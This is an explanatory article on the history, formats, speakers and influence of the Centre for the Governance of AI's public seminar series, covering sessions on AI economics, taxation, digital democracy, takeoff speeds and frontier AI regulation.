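# The public seminar series of the Centre for the Governance of AI and its part in building the field

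## GovAI and the history of its public seminars

AI governance is the study and practice of the rules, institutions and norms that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. It covers topics from arms control to competition law. The field is young, and in its report for 2018 GovAI still described it as being in its infancy. Some organisations therefore put part of their effort into field-building, which means increasing the number, skill and connections of the people in a field rather than producing research.

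The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a non-profit research organisation in London that began within the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. It has held public talks since 2019, first as lectures in Oxford and from May 2020 mostly as webinars. On its events page, *AI Governance Seminars*, GovAI says the talks are meant "to better connect the field of AI governance" and invites people with related work to offer a talk.

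### From a Yale research group to a London non-profit

GovAI has used two founding dates. *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, its 2021 announcement, gives the date as 2018 and lists two predecessors in a footnote: the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which started at Yale in 2016, and the Governance of AI Program, which started at Oxford in 2017. In its annual report for 2025, GovAI (2026) counts from the Yale group and puts the founding "ten years ago". In 2018 it adopted the name "Center for the Governance of AI", which it presented as a way of signalling growth, although the core team then had only five full-time researchers. Its founder, Allan Dafoe, was the director.

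The centre left Oxford in 2021 because Dafoe had the chance to take a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the university would not allow the dual appointment that GovAI needed to remain an Oxford research centre. GovAI also cited the lower administrative overhead of a non-profit and the fact that most of its members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. A commenter on the announcement objected that a DeepMind employee would help lead an organisation that studied the regulation of AI companies. GovAI replied that anyone with a clear conflict of interest would step back from the relevant decision. When GovAI relaunched as a non-profit, Dafoe became president, an advisory role, and Ben Garfinkel, a founding member of the Yale group, ran the organisation as acting director.

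After leaving the university, GovAI worked under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that provides a project with legal status and administrative support. Its sponsor was first the Centre for Effective Altruism and later Effective Ventures. That arrangement ended in 2024. In its report for that year, GovAI (2025) calls itself "an entirely independent organization", with legal entities in the United States and Britain and a formal board in place of the old advisory one. Dafoe left the board in the same reorganisation. In April 2025 the British office moved from Oxford to King's Cross in London.

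### Why a research group would hold public talks

GovAI hosted lectures in Oxford, as university research groups routinely do, but its director also published a theory that supports the practice. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020), an essay published that September, argues that research on the subject does good mostly through its effects on people and only a little through papers. Dafoe wrote mainly for longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, but thought the argument also held for present-day policy.

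The argument works backwards from an important decision made by someone such as an AI researcher, chief executive, general, diplomat or head of state. Research helps by supplying "assets" that improve the decision. These include written answers to questions, a shared perception of the risks, competent advisers, and the credibility and connections that get those advisers a hearing.

Dafoe calls the view that the written answers carry most of the value the "product model" of research. It suits a well-defined problem such as a COVID-19 vaccine, where everybody knows in advance what the finished thing has to do. For AI governance Dafoe thinks it badly underrates the work, and estimates that "perhaps ~80%" of the value lies in assets other than the research product. The list of those assets is worth having in full, since several of them are things a seminar could plausibly supply:

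- diverse expertise brought to bear on the subject
- greater competence among the researchers, as a by-product of doing the work
- authority and prestige for people with thoughtful views on long-term risks
- a larger network, with access to new pools of talent and better career paths
- the screening, training and placing of junior researchers

Dafoe calls this the "field building model". The 80% is his personal estimate, with no calculation behind it. For AI safety, the neighbouring technical field, he estimates that the research product accounts for a larger share of the value, though still under half.

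The argument rests on an analogy with nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee an arms race and the need for global control. But the actual attempt at international control, in 1945 and 1946, depended on details that nobody could have planned for decades earlier, including Soviet-American bargaining, business interest in nuclear energy, and the temperaments of a handful of officials. Dafoe expects the international control of AI to depend on similar details, and predicts that any plan drawn up many years ahead is almost guaranteed to fail. Experts on many subjects would help if they could adapt their knowledge when the time comes and decision-makers already trusted them.

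Dafoe argues for drawing on many disciplines by distinguishing three pictures of advanced AI. In the first, a single system far more capable than any human arrives, perhaps soon and perhaps suddenly, so it makes sense to concentrate on the few groups likely to build it. In the second, an ecology of AI systems and services spreads through society. In the third, AI is a general-purpose technology like steam power or electricity, and causes harm through inequality, surveillance, shifts in military power or a weakening of nuclear deterrence, often with no one person to blame. The more weight one gives to the second and third pictures, the more one needs economists, political scientists and experts on nuclear strategy. Dafoe is unsure which picture will matter most, so he wants a broad portfolio. The essay uses the metaphor of a "Metropolis", densely connected to computer science, social science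 and policymaking, rather than an isolated "Island".

A webinar in which a prominent economist thinks aloud about AI is a cheap way to build a road into Dafoe's Metropolis. This is an inference, because his essay does not mention seminars, and it appeared sixteen months after the first lecture and four months after the first webinar. Two of its concessions also limit its support for seminars. Dafoe concedes that the best way to grow the field may still be to aim at good research, much as governments award science grants on merit and gain trained people as a side benefit. He adds in a footnote that the product model fits better as particular problems become urgent and need a written solution. The case for talks is therefore strongest while a field is young and its questions are still loosely defined.

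GovAI's announcement of the webinars, in May 2020, is more direct evidence of its motives. GovAI posted it on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and recommended the sessions to members considering careers in the governance or economics of AI. But the speakers would often be researchers from outside the movement. So the webinars were partly a recruiting tool and partly a way for an inward-looking community to hear from people it did not already know.

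### From Oxford lectures to webinars

The first talks took place over a few weeks of Oxford's summer term in 2019. Oxford Talks, the university's calendar, lists four under the heading "Governance of AI Seminar Series" on its page *Markus Anderljung*, named after the GovAI project manager who organised them. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, gave two, on 14 and 16 May. The political scientist Michael Horowitz spoke on autonomous weapons on 5 June, and the computer security expert Bruce Schneier spoke on 17 June. All four talks dealt with security in some form. GovAI's report for 2019 also mentions a public event in Oxford on fairness in machine learning, with Silvia Chiappa and William Isaac of DeepMind.

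In the first months of the pandemic, GovAI moved its seminars online and changed their subject matter. In the first webinar, the economists Daron Acemoğlu, Diane Coyle and Joseph Stiglitz discussed COVID-19 and the economics of AI. Four more sessions followed that year: Carles Boix and Tim Besley on capitalism and democracy, Noah Feldman on Facebook's Oversight Board, Ben Jones and Chad Jones on long-run economic growth, and Margaret Roberts on censorship in relation to AI. The four sessions in 2021 featured David Autor on the future of work, Audrey Tang on digital democracy in Taiwan, Stiglitz again on inequality, and Stephanie Bell and Katya Klinova on designing AI for shared prosperity.

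Five of those nine sessions were about economics, or six counting Boix and Besley. GovAI had promised an economic strand from the start, and it had an economist to run it. In the transcript in GovAI's *Daron Acemoğlu, Diane Coyle, and Joseph Stiglitz on COVID-19*, Dafoe hands the first webinar over to Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, a co-author of Stiglitz's who later became GovAI's Economics of AI Lead. Export controls on chip-making equipment came first in the May 2020 notice's list of possible topics, but no session on GovAI's events page is about them.

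After 2021 the programme became more mixed. The three sessions in 2022 covered taxation, with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and the economist William Gale; warfare, with Paul Scharre and Helen Toner; and work, with Korinek and Megan Juelfs. The four in 2023 featured Tom Davidson on how fast AI might advance, Lauren Kahn on military uses, a panel on regulating frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), and Acemoğlu on his book *Power and Progress*. As of June 2026, GovAI's page listed only two for 2024, a January webinar with Scharre and a December entry for Jeffrey Ding's book on technology and great powers, and nothing later.

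GovAI ran five webinars in 2020 with a core team of nine researchers. It ran only two in 2024, when, by its own account, it spent $6.07 million and grew from about 20 full-time staff to 30, so a shortage of people or money cannot explain the decline. A change of purpose is a more likely cause. At the relaunch, GovAI described its mission as building "a global research community" and listed the public seminar series among its core activities, though it warned that it might stop activities if it was not convinced of their impact. Three years later, it reported that its mission was to "help institutions make better AI governance decisions". An organisation with that aim will tend to focus on fellowships and officials, and Dafoe had allowed for something like this in a footnote.

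GovAI reports that it still held a seminar in July 2025, at its London office, on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The events page does not list it, and none of the four 2025 gatherings that GovAI highlights in its report was a public webinar.

### What the archive leaves out

The events page lists 20 sessions: two from 2019, five from 2020, four from 2021, three from 2022, four from 2023 and two from 2024. GovAI introduces them as "some of our events", so the list may be incomplete. It seems to be complete for 2020 and 2021, since it matches the five webinars in GovAI's report for 2020 and the four in its report for 2021.

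The page's gaps are at the beginning, where it omits both of Danzig's lectures and the DeepMind talk. GovAI's report for 2019 confirms that Danzig gave the 14 May lecture. For the 16 May lecture there are only advance listings, including one on Oxford Talks, titled *Technology Roulette*, that describes it as part of GovAI's seminar series for the term. It is unclear whether the DeepMind talk belonged to the series. Adding the missing events gives a total of 21 to 23 sessions.

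Two other announced sessions have no recording on the page. Oxford Talks lists a discussion between Carl Frey, Michael Osborne and Helen Toner, "China Won't Win the Race for AI Dominance", as part of the series. The discussion probably never took place, since it is missing from GovAI's own list of 2020 webinars and Frey's speaker entry on Oxford Talks has only an ethics seminar from that January. GovAI also promised seminars for spring 2022 with Altman, Scharre and Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The page has entries for Altman and Scharre but not for Karnofsky, and it is unclear whether his seminar happened.

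For at least seven of the 20 sessions, the date on the page conflicts with an advance listing or with GovAI's own description of the event. Oxford Talks' *Ben Jones* and *David Autor* supply two of the corrections. Ding's book talk may be an eighth case, because AI Governance Initiative's *Past Events*, the calendar of a separate Oxford group, lists a talk with the same title two weeks earlier, though that could have been a different event.

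| Session | Date on the events page | Date elsewhere | Source of the other date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz | 16 July 2019 | 5 June 2019 | Oxford Talks |
| Acemoğlu, Coyle and Stiglitz | 13 May 2020 | 20 May 2020 | GovAI, advance notice |
| Jones and Jones | 14 October 2020 | 7 October 2020 | Oxford Talks |
| Autor | 19 January 2021 | 20 January 2021 | Oxford Talks |
| Scharre and Toner | 9 February 2022 | April 2022 | GovAI, event description |
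| Davidson | 20 April 2023 | March 2023 | GovAI, event description |
| Frontier AI regulation | 29 October 2023 | July 2023 | GovAI, event description |
| Ding | 11 December 2024 | 26 November 2024 | AI Governance Initiative |

Most of the page dates fall after the event and may record when GovAI posted the summary. But three fall before it, so posting dates cannot explain all the discrepancies. The Altman session has the same date as the session with Scharre and Toner, 9 February 2022, so its real date is also doubtful. None of the known discrepancies moves a session into a different year, so the yearly counts are unaffected.

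## How a session works: speakers, discussants and audience

GovAI wanted many speakers from outside effective altruism, but in its May 2020 announcement it asked members of the movement's forum whom to invite. Nobody commented. Personal contacts seem to have mattered more. Korinek, who moderated several of the economic sessions, had written a paper with Stiglitz before the first webinar. When the tax economist William Gale appeared with Sam Altman in 2022, he was Korinek's colleague at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

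Anyone could attend. The University of Oxford (2020) listed a 2020 session on censorship as free and open to the public, with compulsory booking through Crowdcast, a website for live video events. (It dated the session 28 October, a month earlier than the events page does.) The first webinar started at 5 pm in Britain (9 am in California) and ran for 75 minutes. For a speaker in Taiwan, GovAI moved the start to 10 am in Britain (2 am in California) and promised a recording to people who could not attend. GovAI has posted recordings of many sessions, some with edited transcripts.

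### Five formats

Somebody from GovAI usually opens and moderates the session. Often an invited expert, the discussant, responds to the main speaker before the audience asks questions. GovAI uses the word "discussant" loosely. In its report for 2020, it calls Dafoe and Korinek discussants at the first webinar, although Dafoe only introduced the event and Korinek chaired it. The session on long-run growth had three discussants (Korinek, Rachael Ngai and Phil Trammell) for two main speakers.

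The sessions take roughly five forms:

- a lecture, such as Horowitz's on autonomous weapons in Oxford in 2019
- a panel with discussants, as when Noah Feldman spoke about Facebook's Oversight Board and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Gillian Hadfield responded
- a book talk, such as Carles Boix's on *Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads*, with Tim Besley
- the presentation of a draft paper, as with Tom Davidson's on how fast AI might advance
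- the discussion of a new white paper, for which GovAI's *How Should Frontier AI Models be Regulated?* (2023) is the example: two lead authors discussed their proposals with Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face and Jeremy Howard of Fast.ai

Margaret Roberts's session on censorship falls between the last two, since she and Jeffrey Ding discussed a recent paper she wrote with Eddie Yang. Roberts and Yang compared word embeddings, which are numerical representations of words that software learns from text. They trained one set on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and another on the uncensored Chinese Wikipedia. The two sets linked concepts such as democracy and freedom with very different adjectives, so a government's censorship can affect AI systems even when their developers never intended it.

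The format probably affects what a discussant can achieve, since a good objection can still improve a draft but can only help the audience once a book is published.

### The first webinar

Dafoe began by greeting viewers in Portugal, Shanghai and Brazil and explaining the term "governance", which he thought many of them might not know. According to GovAI's transcript, Korinek then asked what the pandemic could teach economists about automation. He said that doctors learn most about the body when it is sick, and that COVID-19 had just destroyed hundreds of millions of jobs. Acemoğlu, Coyle and Stiglitz spoke in that order. They had about eight minutes each and had not coordinated beforehand.

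Acemoğlu presented work with Pascual Restrepo on why American wages had stagnated. They distinguish automation, which moves tasks from people to machines and lowers demand for labour, from inventions that give people new tasks and raise that demand. For four decades after the Second World War the two effects roughly cancelled out, and the private sector's wage bill grew by more than 2% a year. Over the next three decades automation displaced labour about 30–40% faster, while the creation of new tasks slowed by about as much. The wage bill more or less stopped growing after 2000, and labour's share of national income fell by almost ten points in about 15 years.

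Acemoğlu thought the tax code was part of the explanation. The United States kept taxing labour at a steady rate while its taxes on software and equipment fell almost to zero, so firms had reason to install machines that were hardly better than the workers they replaced. He feared that lockdowns would push firms to install more of them. He thought governments could redirect technology, but only with institutions that people trusted, and he considered the American response to the pandemic a spectacular failure. He hoped for a rebuilt welfare state, kept in check by a deeper democracy.

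Coyle was more concerned with the limits of AI as a tool of government. A machine learning system maximises a fixed objective, whereas politics often works because vague objectives allow people with different aims to agree on the same action. Models also break down when a shock changes the relationships they learned from past data, as the pandemic had done. She also worried that large digital companies would come out of the crisis stronger, and she wanted regulators to stand firm. She argued that "almost no data is personal", because one person's infection status matters to everybody nearby. She thought the public interest in sharing health and location data outweighed privacy in a pandemic, and that governments should not have to depend on the goodwill of Google and Apple to get it.

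Stiglitz argued that markets handle large structural changes badly. Robots do not catch the coronavirus or need social distancing, so the disease had raised the effective cost of employing people. He doubted that American politics would cope, noting that Congress had required paid sick leave for COVID-19 but exempted companies with more than 500 workers, which employ almost half of the private-sector workforce. He was more worried about Africa, because automation could close off the cheap-labour manufacturing that had made East Asia richer. He said governments should steer innovation towards tools that assist workers, and could attach conditions to the emergency loans they were making.

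Viewers typed questions into a box and voted for the ones they liked. Several asked whether everyone would share in the abundance that automation might create. Stiglitz replied that extra resources could in principle make every group better off, through taxes, competition policy and changes to intellectual property rules. Coyle contrasted the nineteenth century, when automation came with low wage growth, with the 1950s and 1960s, when it came with good middle-class jobs. She thought skills were one of the keys to the difference. Acemoğlu said that he would "ever so slightly disagree". He argued that a machine only a little cheaper than a worker adds almost nothing to productivity, and that the good decades depended on other technologies that arrived alongside automation. He saw no great precedent for shared prosperity that rested on redistribution.

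This was the session's most important disagreement because it concerned whether governments should let automation proceed and compensate those it harms or try to change which technologies firms develop, but it did not last. Another viewer had asked about "predistribution", meaning policies that make market incomes more equal before taxes and benefits. Acemoğlu called it critical. Coyle and Stiglitz agreed, and Stiglitz added that workers should have seats on company boards.

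Korinek asked what had surprised the panellists, and Acemoğlu said that he had partly changed his mind about privacy. He used to see the control of data by governments and companies as a threat to democracy, but now thought that contact tracing justified using all the available data, provided that governments tightened the protections afterwards. Stiglitz replied that people would not trust any new institution while economic inequality turned into political inequality.

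All three panellists wanted a stronger state and a change in the direction of technology. Nobody argued that markets would adjust well by themselves, so a newcomer to the economics of AI would have heard a sophisticated case for only one side. Korinek closed by announcing that all three had agreed to give full webinars in the coming months. Stiglitz returned a year later and Acemoğlu after more than three years, but Coyle does not appear on the events page again.

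### Sam Altman and William Gale on taxation

Korinek set up the 2022 session as a meeting of two professions that sometimes speak different languages. To a technologist, AGI means "artificial general intelligence", roughly human-level AI, while to an American tax expert it means "adjusted gross income". GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022) contains the transcript.

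In his essay "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman had predicted that AI would drive the price of many kinds of labour towards zero. In the webinar he expected the cost of intelligence to halve every two years or so. His remedy was "Make everybody an owner". An American Equity Fund, financed by taxes on companies' market value and on land, would give ordinary people a stake in the growth. He asked the audience to take the technological forecast seriously but described his economic and policy predictions as "probably bad".

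Gale was sympathetic but questioned both halves of this. On the forecast, he cited Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of labour-intensive services to resist productivity gains. A haircut takes about as long as it did 300 years ago, and health care and education also need a lot of human contact. He said that productivity doubling every four years in just half of the economy would already be a massive change. His main concern was speed. An economy can absorb driverless cars if drivers move to other jobs over many years, but would suffer badly if they all lost their work overnight.

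On tax, Gale agreed with Altman that the income tax was the wrong instrument, because it falls increasingly on labour, but he thought a wealth tax would be hard to administer. If the government taxes only companies and land, rich people can move their money into gold, art and yachts, and if it taxes everything, somebody has to value each painting every year. He suggested combining a value-added tax with a universal basic income, which he had found could be more progressive than the income tax. Altman answered that listed companies are easy to value because they have a share price, and that yachts hardly matter because they do not compound in value. His reply works fairly well for listed companies but less well for private businesses, which have no daily price.

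Gale liked Bill Gates's proposal for a robot tax much less. He could not see what would count as a robot if a washing machine also saves labour, and he thought it counterproductive to tax investment that most other policies subsidise. Acemoğlu had complained about that same subsidy in the first webinar, and would presumably have removed it first. In April 2026, Altman's company, OpenAI, floated a tax on automated labour, as InvestmentNews reported in *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets* (2026). Angelo (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess* that Altman wanted Washington to tax AI's winners. Gale's question about definitions would also apply to automated labour.

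Audience questions took up about 24 of the session's 54 minutes. People raised a virtual hand and spoke, or typed in the chat for Korinek to read out. The economist Daniel Susskind raised what he calls the "contribution problem": a basic income distributes money but gives people no way to contribute to society and be seen doing so. Altman agreed that income was only half of the solution. Gale thought the evidence showed only a modest fall in work, and suggested a wage subsidy to draw people into jobs. Ben Garfinkel asked why it mattered whether people received shares or cash. Gale said it made little difference at first, though people were more likely to save shares. Altman thought that someone with a share of Amazon would be pleased when it rose instead of resenting Jeff Bezos.

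The two speakers differed most sharply after Jenny Xiao asked about poorer countries. Gale expected that until there was a global solution, resources would flow towards the United States and Europe and the gap would widen. About a minute later Altman guessed, with low confidence, that low-wage countries would benefit most, but nobody followed up on the difference.

GovAI had chosen speakers from outside its circle, but at least five of the nine people who asked questions already had ties to it. Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung worked there, Andrew Trask had been an affiliate, and Katya Klinova and Phil Trammell had taken part in earlier webinars. People without such ties may have had a better chance of asking a question at the first webinar, which had a question box.

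### Audrey Tang and Hélène Landemore on digital democracy

In March 2021 the main speaker was Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's Digital Minister, and the discussant was the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore. The notice on the University of Oxford's *Governance of AI Seminar Series* page lists Dafoe as moderator, but GovAI later listed Garfinkel as the third participant, so Garfinkel may have replaced Dafoe.

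Much of the discussion concerned vTaiwan, an online process for finding agreement between groups that disagree. Participants first gather facts and evidence, then deliberate in large numbers through Polis, a program that uses machine learning. According to GovAI's *Audrey Tang and Hélène Landemore on Taiwan’s Digital Democracy*, people had used vTaiwan on more than 30 issues, and the government had acted decisively on some of them, including the regulation of Uber. GovAI saw vTaiwan as an example of "structured transparency", its term for letting people make good use of information without enabling misuse.

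GovAI's written summary covers only Tang's side of the conversation, so Landemore's response is available only in the recording. Her own work suggests a likely challenge. In *Open Democracy*, a lecture on her book of that name, she argues that citizens' participation should do more than supplement the work of elected representatives. In vTaiwan, citizens deliberate and the government then decides whether to act, which looks rather like a supplement. A more radical design would choose citizens by lot and give them real power. Tang has said elsewhere that Taiwan did not start with random selection because the country had no jury system, so people had no experience of it.

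A similar issue came up in the Altman session a year later. Zoe Cremer asked in the chat how his plan compared with "Landemore and Tang's radical proposal" for distributed decision-making, and whether there was any reason to prefer spreading ownership to spreading political control. Altman said both were necessary. Gale doubted that the public system could do anything that was both substantial and right.

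### Who spoke, and about what

GovAI names 29 people in the session titles on its events page, and the webinar on frontier AI regulation adds three more, counting everyone on its panel except the hosts. Eight of these 32 people appeared twice. The table sorts them by their main job when they first spoke.

| Main job at the time | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | 19 | Acemoğlu, Autor, Besley, Boix, Coyle, Ding, Feldman, Fischer, Hadfield, Horowitz, Ben Jones, Chad Jones, Juelfs, Korinek, Landemore, Marinescu, Roberts, Schneier, Stiglitz |
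| Think tank or other non-profit | 8 | Anderljung, Bell, Davidson, Gale, Kahn, Klinova, Scharre, Toner |
| Company | 4 | Altman, Howard, O'Keefe, Solaiman |
| Serving official | 1 | Tang |

A few of these classifications are debatable. Bruce Schneier also worked for IBM, and Fast.ai is as much a research group as a company. But under any reasonable classification, academics are a majority and Tang is the only serving official.

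The people on screen were mostly professors, which fits the series' aim of finding good researchers. Describing the series as featuring policymakers would be misleading, unless the word includes people who used to be in government. Coyle had advised the British Treasury, and Stiglitz had chaired the US President's Council of Economic Advisers. Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary whose lectures are missing from the page, would be another example. Policymakers may well have watched the seminars.

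Eight of the 20 sessions are about economics, and most of those are about jobs, wages and inequality. Six are about security or the balance of power between states, and four are about democracy and the control of information. The other two are Davidson's session and the one on frontier AI regulation.

Export controls and AI surveillance were both on GovAI's 2020 list of subjects, but neither got a session of its own. Before 2023, the closest the series came to industry self-governance was Feldman's talk on a social media company's content rules. Dafoe also promised a conversation on cooperation between the United States and China. The page lists Roberts on Chinese censorship and Ding on great powers, but no speaker from a Chinese institution. It has no session on European law either, although GovAI sent the European Commission recommendations on AI in 2020.

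## How ideas and contacts travelled from the seminars

GovAI's report for 2021 links to a recording or summary of each webinar that year, but it gives no viewing figures and does not trace what resulted from the webinars. Evidence of the seminars' influence has to come from how other people used the recordings, and from which speakers worked together before and after appearing at the same event.

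### Recordings and transcripts

The clearest case of reuse is at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, which published excerpts from the first webinar with a link to the recording. Korinek, who had chaired the session, taught at Darden, so he was promoting his own event. The editors cut each eight-minute talk to a few lines. They kept Acemoğlu's claim that firms, workers, scientists and regulators choose the path of technology, but dropped the wage figures behind it. They also left out the panel's argument about redistribution, so readers of the excerpts would not learn that the three economists had disagreed.

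Other evidence is scarce. Web searches turn up no audience figures for the recordings and no reading list that assigns any of them. The closest match is from BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety. It offers an audio version of Altman's *Moore's Law for Everything*, the essay he discussed with William Gale at the 2022 seminar, and asks students to consider how Altman's position might affect his recommendations. Gale's objections would help with that exercise, but BlueDot's notes on the essay do not mention the seminar.

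### Korinek and Stiglitz

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz had known each other for well over a decade when they shared the first webinar in May 2020. Korinek (2025) names Stiglitz in his CV as the sponsor of his doctoral dissertation, which he completed at Columbia in 2007. They wrote together about company taxation in *Dividend taxation and intertemporal tax arbitrage* (2009) and about AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017). They published more papers together in February and March 2021 and held a session of their own that May. Those dates alone could suggest that the series led to their collaboration, but it began years earlier.

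If anything, Korinek's collaboration with Stiglitz helped to create the series. According to GovAI's transcript of the first webinar, Dafoe told viewers that he had first noticed Korinek because of the paper with Stiglitz on income distribution and unemployment.

Their February 2021 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, shows how an idea reached the series from outside. Korinek and Stiglitz start from the premise that better technology could let everybody earn more, but markets need not share out the gains that way. Wages fall if firms want less labour at the old wage. A government can tax the winners within its own country, who often did nothing to earn their gains, and compensate the losers, but no institution can do this across borders.

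A simple model shows how AI could hurt a country that exports natural resources. World output is *Y* = *L*^γ *N*^(1−γ), where *L* is skilled labour in rich countries and *N* is the exporter's resources. In a competitive market, the exporter receives a share 1−γ of output. If AI helps firms use fewer resources and that share falls from 40% to 30%, world output has to grow by a third for the exporter to earn as much as before.

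Three months later, Stiglitz gave a version of this argument without the algebra in GovAI's webinar *Joseph Stiglitz & Anton Korinek on AI and Inequality*. The webinar was useful because it took a finished argument to people who would never read a working paper, but it did not produce the argument. Korinek and Stiglitz thank participants at a 2020 conference of the International Monetary Fund and the Institute for New Economic Thinking in their acknowledgements, but do not mention GovAI.

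The March paper, in the *British Medical Journal*, is slightly more likely to have been influenced by the seminars. It deals with COVID-19, automation and inequality, almost exactly the subject of the first webinar ten months earlier. But two economists with their interests could easily have written it without the event.

Of all the relationships, the series most plausibly strengthened the one between Korinek and GovAI. In May 2020 Dafoe introduced him as a partner from the University of Virginia. A year later he was a GovAI research affiliate, and by early 2022 he was its economics lead. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) lists his evidence to a US Senate forum on AI and jobs as part of the organisation's own policy work, and reports that GovAI hired its first staff researcher on the automation of labour. Dafoe and Korinek were already talking before the first webinar, so they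 might have worked together anyway, but running a series for two years gave them a regular reason to do so.

### Hadfield, Horowitz and Ding

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, took part in the seminars and later co-wrote papers on AI, which is the order a field-builder would hope for. She joined Bruce Schneier's session in June 2019 and was a discussant at a session on Facebook's Oversight Board in September 2020. In 2021 she, Dafoe and four others argued in a *Nature* comment that scientists should design AI systems to cooperate with people and with each other. She also co-wrote the 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation and a 2024 paper on computing power that GovAI highlighted in its annual report. In the 2024 paper, she and her co-authors argue that governments can use chips as a lever because, unlike data and algorithms, chips are easy to detect and count, and few companies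 make them.

Hadfield could have joined either of the two later papers through OpenAI, even if she had never appeared in a seminar. She listed OpenAI among her affiliations on the 2023 paper, and several of her co-authors worked there. The *Nature* comment is harder to explain this way because Dafoe led it, but his other co-authors included researchers at DeepMind and Microsoft, any of whom might have invited her.

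Michael Horowitz's case is similar. He lectured in Oxford in the summer of 2019, and in 2021 he, Dafoe and several GovAI researchers published two papers based on a survey of 524 machine learning researchers. One covered the respondents' views on ethics and governance, and the other covered where they preferred to live and work. Lauren Kahn also co-wrote both papers, but she did not speak in the series until 2023. Since her joint research came before her invitation, the order of events is weak evidence of the seminars' influence in Horowitz's and Hadfield's cases.

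The same caution applies to Korinek and Phil Trammell, who were both discussants at the online session on economic growth in October 2020. GovAI lists their joint survey of growth under advanced AI among its 2021 publications, but the Global Priorities Institute, where Trammell worked, lists it as a 2020 working paper, so they must have been writing it before the session.

Jeffrey Ding already worked at GovAI when he discussed censorship with Margaret Roberts in 2020, so he did not need a seminar to meet people there. In 2021 he and Dafoe published a paper on which technologies deserve attention from the highest levels of the state. That November he argued in a preprint, "The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers", that a country can overtake the industrial leader by spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy. Most theories of great powers focus instead on the moment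 of invention. Ding developed the argument into a book, which he presented in the series in 2024.

GovAI supported Ding as a young researcher for several years and then gave him an audience. The support probably mattered much more than the two appearances. GovAI's 2021 publication list includes no joint work by him and Roberts, although sharing a session might have led to some.

### Tom Davidson's draft on takeoff speeds

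In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy presented "What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds". He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. People in the field call this period "takeoff".

Davidson measured progress in "effective compute", which is the amount of computation used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. He assumed that enough effective compute would produce AI able to do any given share of the tasks. The length of takeoff then depends on how much more effective compute full automation requires than 20% automation, and on how fast effective compute grows. If full automation required 10,000 times as much and effective compute grew tenfold a year, takeoff would last four years.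 But Davidson expected growth to speed up during takeoff, because AI would start doing some of the work of designing chips and algorithms, and investors would spend more as the systems became more valuable.

His median estimate was about three years, with a wide range on either side. The size of the gap is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody had direct evidence of how much harder the last tasks would be than the first. The result also depends on how much slow steps, such as physical experiments and building chip factories, would hold everything else back.

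The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because Davidson made it when AI did little of the research that improves AI. AI now does a good deal of that research, so the feedback in his model is no longer hypothetical, though this does not show how long the whole process will take. Davidson has since moved to Forethought, a research group in Oxford, and has continued to study whether AI could automate its own development.

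The audience at this session had a real chance to change the research because the paper was still a draft, but there is no public record of whether they did. Davidson had also put the draft online in January, so people outside GovAI's audience could send him comments too.

### The webinar on frontier AI regulation

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that governments should regulate the most capable AI models because companies' self-regulation would probably not be enough. It defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to seriously threaten public safety.

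The paper gives three reasons why such models are hard to regulate in the usual way. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and escape detection. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use. Models also spread easily, because running one takes far fewer resources than training it. Someone who steals a model or downloads an open one can therefore use capabilities that only a rich company could have developed.

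The proposed system has three parts. Experts would develop and update safety standards. Developers would have to register and report to regulators, so that governments know what is being built. Governments would need a way to enforce the standards, perhaps legal powers for a regulator or a licence requirement for frontier models. As a start, the paper proposes that developers assess risks before releasing a model, let outsiders examine it, use the results to decide whether and how to release it, and keep watching for new dangers afterwards.

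GovAI held its webinar later in July, after the paper had come out. The discussants included Jeremy Howard of Fast.ai, who had just published an essay against this kind of proposal, "AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment". Howard argued that licensing would concentrate power in the few companies and governments allowed to hold the best models, and that wide access was the better protection. *Frontier AI Regulation*, as GovAI summarised it, accepts that open release of less capable models is an important public good, but calls for more caution at the frontier. The disagreement is over whether a powerful model does more harm when anybody can use it or when only a few people can.

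GovAI reports that the paper was cited in expert testimony to both houses of Congress and in the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. It links to testimony that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning, gave to a Senate committee on 25 July 2023 and that the policy analyst Samuel Hammond gave to a House committee that December. Bengio also chaired the international report, so two of the three citations involve him.

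Other evidence suggests that the paper had a wider influence. The law firm Bristows, in *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, claimed that much of the summit's focus drew on it. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, called it the main existing paper proposing such regulation. It also discussed the paper's definition of "frontier", which is based on how dangerous a model is rather than whether it is ahead of other models.

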